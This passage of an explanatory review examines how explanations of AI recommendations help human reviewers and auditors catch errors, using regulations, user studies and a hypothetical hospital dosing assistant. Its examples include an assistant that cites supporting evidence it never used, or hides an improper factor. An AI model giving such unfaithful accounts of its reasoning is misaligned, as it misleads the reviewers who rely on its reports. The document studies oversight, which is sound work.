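| Regulation B | The applicant can correct errors, improve her application or suspect discrimination. | Factors the lender actually used, including every principal one | How to rank factors that act jointly |
| GDPR | The affected person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. | The procedure actually applied to her data | Whether to show what would have changed the result, and how many items to vary |
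| Article 86 | The affected person can challenge the organisation's decision. | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Which elements are "main", and whether they include the system's own evidence |
| FDA guidance | The professional can reject the recommendation before acting on it. | A basis that she can check for support | Whether the software has to have used that basis |

Of these readers, only the medical professional sees the explanation before the decision is made. She can compare it with the patient's record, so supporting evidence is directly useful to her. The others usually want to change a decision that has already been made, so they need to know what it depended on. If a lender gives a rejected applicant a good reason that it never used, the applicant could spend a year correcting the wrong thing.

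None of the four rules gives the reader of an explanation a way to rerun the system on altered data. A loan applicant can check whether her credit utilization figure is wrong, but only the lender, or an authority that can examine its model, can check whether correcting the figure would have changed the decision.

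## Which property helps a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation?

The pharmacist who reviews the hospital assistant's advice wants to reject wrong doses and accept right ones. An explanation helps her only if it looks different when something has gone wrong. Whether it does depends on the kind of failure.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Hospital example | What exposes it | What it can pass |
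|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not support the recommendation. | The assistant lowers the dose because of a guideline for another drug, and cites that guideline. | Reading the cited documents | Sufficiency and necessity, because the assistant did use the guideline |
| The evidence supports the recommendation, but the model reached it another way. | The assistant suggests the lower dose whatever the record contains, and cites report A and the right guideline. | Removing or altering the cited documents | Support and sufficiency |
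| An improper factor influenced the answer and goes unmentioned. | The assistant treats the heading "Renal Clinic" on the parking letter as a sign of kidney disease. | Altering the letter | Support, sufficiency and necessity |
| The model ignored contrary evidence. | A newer lab report shows that the kidneys have recovered, but the assistant cites only report A and the guideline. | Reading the rest of the record | Support, sufficiency and necessity |

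No test limited to the cited evidence reliably exposes the last two failures, though a sufficiency test can sometimes suggest that an improper factor was involved. For example, if report A and the guideline alone lead to the usual dose, something else in the record must have contributed to the recommendation, but the test doesn't identify it.

Suppose a record contains lab reports A and B, the guideline and the parking letter, and two assistants cite report A and the guideline. The first lowers the dose if the record contains the guideline and at least one lab report showing poor kidney function. The second follows the same rule but also accepts the letter's heading in place of a lab report. Both recommend the lower dose whether they get the full record or only report A and the guideline. Both switch to the usual dose if the tester removes the guideline, but neither switches if she removes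 only report A, because report B is still there. So she can't distinguish the two assistants by keeping or deleting the documents they cite. But if the next patient has healthy kidneys and the same letter, only the second assistant will get the dose wrong.

When the assistant ignores the newer lab report, it behaves exactly as it would if the report did not exist. Every test of report A and the guideline therefore gives the same result whether there is no newer report and the lower dose is right, or there is one and the lower dose is wrong. Removing the newer report also changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. To catch the error, the tester has to know that the report should have changed the dose, which she can learn only by reading it.

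### The case for support

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. Its main example is an AI system that says whether a maze has a way out. Solving the maze takes a while, but if the system draws a path, a person can quickly see whether it works and has to solve the maze herself only when the path runs through a wall. The person and the system together can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is.

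Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In most of the 24, the explanation showed which features had influenced the model. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

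Fok and Weld give two reasons why knowing how a model reached its answer often doesn't help with a single decision. A model can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, which reassures the reader. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and the reader may then wrongly reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and think explanations of a model's reasoning may be more useful for debugging and audits.

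Checking an explanation also has to be easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes earlier failures to reduce overreliance to tasks where checking and doing took about the same effort. A reviewer can quickly compare two lab values with one dosing rule, but checking that nothing in a long record contradicts them takes longer.

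In another version of the maze, the question is which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld didn't test this version, but they expect that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, because a person also needs the shortest paths to the other two. Similarly, when the record contains contrary evidence, the pharmacist needs the evidence for both doses to choose between them.

### How well do people check support?

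The argument for support assumes that people can tell when a source supports an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw a retrieval system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own.

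Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with the system, their response depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| The system was right and the physician was wrong: she adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
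| The system was wrong and the physician was right: she kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when they found no support for it. But in 23 of the 48 cases in the bottom row, they thought a passage supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians had trouble distinguishing a passage about the right disease or drug from one that establishes the answer.

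The study does not show that the citations caused the physicians to give in, because no group saw the answers without citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly varied the evidence people were given. They recruited 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

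| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the errors they made differed greatly. People who read the written explanations accepted well over half of the wrong answers, while people who saw the paragraphs rejected more of the right ones.

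The instructions may have contributed to this. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had some reason to trust the explanations. But the prompt told the language model to justify the answer, although it sometimes generated objections to wrong answers anyway.

They also had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence that people rely too much on automated advice and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that matched their work.

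Persuasive text has misled both clinicians and laypeople. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study in a simulated clinical setting, written explanations led clinicians to rely far too much on the AI, although the explanations could help when combined with highlighted images. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The trade publication DHInsights reports that a wrong AI diagnosis reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when shown with a written explanation.

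A reviewer can read an argument based on a source more quickly than the source itself, but the checking she was supposed to do has already been done for her.

### The case for necessity

Some reviewers need to know what would change the decision. A loan applicant may be looking for errors worth correcting, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient's dose depends on the heading of a parking letter. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung-cancer detector that highlights an artifact outside the lung. That highlight should worry a doctor even if the diagnosis is right.

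Counterfactual explanations give this information directly, for example "the assistant would have suggested the usual dose if report A had been normal". They might also make readers think harder by having them imagine a different answer. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, tested this with seven therapists and ten laypeople. The participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement.

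Each participant judged eight cases in each of two conditions. They judged first alone and then with the AI's rating, which was wrong in five of the eight cases. In one condition, they saw the three measurements that had most influenced the AI, such as shoulder angle. In the other, they also saw how the measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different rating. The table shows the effect of adding these counterfactuals.

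| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI ratings accepted | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 28 fewer, out of 50 |
| Right AI ratings rejected | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 5 fewer, out of 56 | 24 fewer, out of 80 |

Together, the participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions out of 136, the 21% reduction that Lee and Chew emphasize. But this reduction depends on the AI having been wrong most of the time. If the therapists reviewed 100 cases with an AI that was right in 90 of them, and counterfactuals changed their behaviour at the same rates, they would accept about 3 fewer wrong ratings but reject about 26 more right ones. People might behave differently with a better AI, and accepting a wrong rating could do more harm than rejecting a right one. Still, the result could come from general distrust rather than better detection of errors, since participants'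 trust in the AI fell from 74 to 45 out of 100 when they saw counterfactuals.

The benefit also looks smaller if we compare participants' decisions with their own unaided judgments. When the AI was wrong, therapists' F1 scores fell by 8.6 points with the measurements alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. Neither kind of explanation fully protected people from wrong advice. Participants also took 18 seconds longer to decide with counterfactuals, so the extra time or information may have helped regardless of the counterfactuals' content.

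Counterfactuals don't always make people more sceptical. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but only when people could see all the features. Counterfactuals that gave a single value had no significant effect.

People may also find counterfactuals more useful than they are. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants judged them more helpful than causal explanations when the AI was correct, but predicted its decisions no more accurately. Counterfactuals can also mislead people about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people. After reading counterfactuals, laypeople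 were more likely to believe that the features the AI used were real causes, although an AI may have learned only a correlation.

Finally, a reviewer may see an explanation of a biased model and still not recognize the bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations, which *AI Consilium* describes as visual, did not help the clinicians recognize the bias. A sentence saying that the dose depended on a parking letter would be easier to interpret than a highlighted image, but someone would first have to find that dependence.

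### Using both, or choosing by purpose

A third position is that reviewers need both kinds of test because each catches failures that the other misses. Reading the guideline reveals that it covers the wrong drug, while a necessity test, which alters the guideline, reveals that the assistant ignores it. The four failures support this position but also show its limit. If both tests covered only the cited documents, even a perfect result would not reveal the parking letter or the newer lab report.

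Evidence for the other answer could help with the newer lab report. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment with only ten participants. Showing them evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved diagnostic accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. The review's largest study of counterfactual images had 118 participants, but the reported outcomes include trust and satisfaction, which can improve without helping anyone catch an error. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that reasons against the AI's answer reduce over-reliance, and proposes showing them when a user's trust is high.

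However, more evidence takes longer to read, and a reviewer may not need all of it. Shanklin and colleagues instead argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the choice of test. They describe three kinds of reasons for choosing a test: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. For example, a clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, while a developer may want to find the misleading feature behind a known error.

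This explains why Fok and Weld can, without contradiction, recommend checkable answers for single decisions and accounts of the model's reasoning for audits. But a purpose doesn't always settle the choice. A credit notice is supposed to help applicants correct errors, but Shanklin and colleagues could not use that purpose to derive a rule for ranking factors that act together. A reviewer may also have two purposes, as the pharmacist does if she must both approve today's dose and report faults in the assistant.

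### Lawyers and human-rights cases

Professionals may reject evidence that scores high for sufficiency and necessity. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They then used two methods to extract rationales from the case documents. MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for compact rationales. ISR is a version of Chrysostomou and Aletras's method that tries several rationales for each text.

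A legal expert reviewed the rationales for ten cases without seeing the rest of the text. She judged whether they supported a violation and, more strictly, whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. The table compares her verdicts with the model's normalized scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Sufficiency for the model | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
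|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | not reviewed |

MaRC scored best of all the methods tested, partly because it searches for passages that meet these criteria. The expert still found most of its rationales unconvincing. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or lists of numbers and dates. A second expert, who selected rationales by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. Her selections contained fewer words in total than MaRC's, but the reviewing expert found them far more sufficient.

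The classifier may have relied on text that justifies nothing, the first of the four failures. Or the methods may have cut useful sentences into pieces, since the expert noticed that important words often came just before or after a highlighted passage. The scores can't distinguish these explanations. They also conflicted with other automatic tests. The classifier's F1 was 0.77 on full documents but only 0.58 on MaRC's rationales alone, and a version of the remove-and-retrain test ranked ISR above MaRC. Namazov and colleagues warn that using either sufficiency or comprehensiveness alone could be misleading, but in this study even good scores on both did not make the evidence legally convincing.

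The study is small, and one expert made all the final judgments. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, so the results show whether the rationales could justify a correct outcome but not whether they would help a lawyer catch a wrong prediction. Namazov and colleagues also tried to replace the expert with three language models. The models' highest agreement with her on whether the rationales were enough was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71).

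### Reviewing one case or auditing many

A reviewer has little time for each case. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or less than two minutes each. Lee and Chew's participants took about a minute per case. In that time, the pharmacist can read a lab value and a paragraph of the guideline but can't design an experiment.

Time pressure can also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a percentage in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their judgment to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times (about 7% of the 560 assessments). Time pressure did not change how often they overturned right judgments, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

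An auditor studies how the system behaves over many cases and can prepare the tests in advance, so the two kinds of review can use different tests.

| Test | Reviewing one case | Auditing many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited evidence support the answer? | Yes, if the passages are short | Experts can check a sample, and automatic judges can check more with some errors |
| Is there contrary evidence? | A targeted search of the record | Add a contrary result to many records and see whether the answers change |
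| Does the answer change without the cited evidence, or with only that evidence? | Yes, if the system runs these tests before the review | Yes |
| Do documents matter in pairs or larger groups? | Only for a disputed decision | Yes, for a sample |
| Does an improper factor matter? | Only if the reviewer already suspects one | Alter the factor in many records and compare the answers |

The third row would be fairly easy for the hospital to provide. For each recommendation, the software could rerun the assistant once without the cited documents and once with only those documents from the record, then show the pharmacist both answers. If the answer stayed the same without the cited documents, that would be a warning but not proof of a fault, because other documents in the record might support the same answer.

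Testing many records matters most for detecting improper factors. Suppose the heading on the parking letter changes the dose for 2% of patients whose records contain such a letter. A pharmacist who removed the heading from one of these records would have a 98% chance of seeing no change in dose. An auditor who removed it from 150 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, if the assistant always gives the same answer for the same record. If its answers vary, she would need repeated runs to separate the heading's effect from chance, as in the tests of omitted patient attributes.

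Expert judgment is the expensive part of an audit. When Namazov and colleagues developed their guidelines, their experts spent about an hour on each decision, and the annotation cost thousands of euros. At that rate, 150 cases would take nearly a month of full-time work, whereas removing a heading from 150 records and rerunning the assistant takes almost no expert time. An audit can therefore test thousands of cases for dependence but usually has to check support in a much smaller sample.

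The auditor can only alter factors that someone has thought of, and nobody would think of altering a parking letter without a reason. Individual reviews can supply that reason. If the pharmacist keeps rejecting low doses for patients with healthy kidneys, and most of those patients have letters from the same clinic, the auditor knows which document to change.
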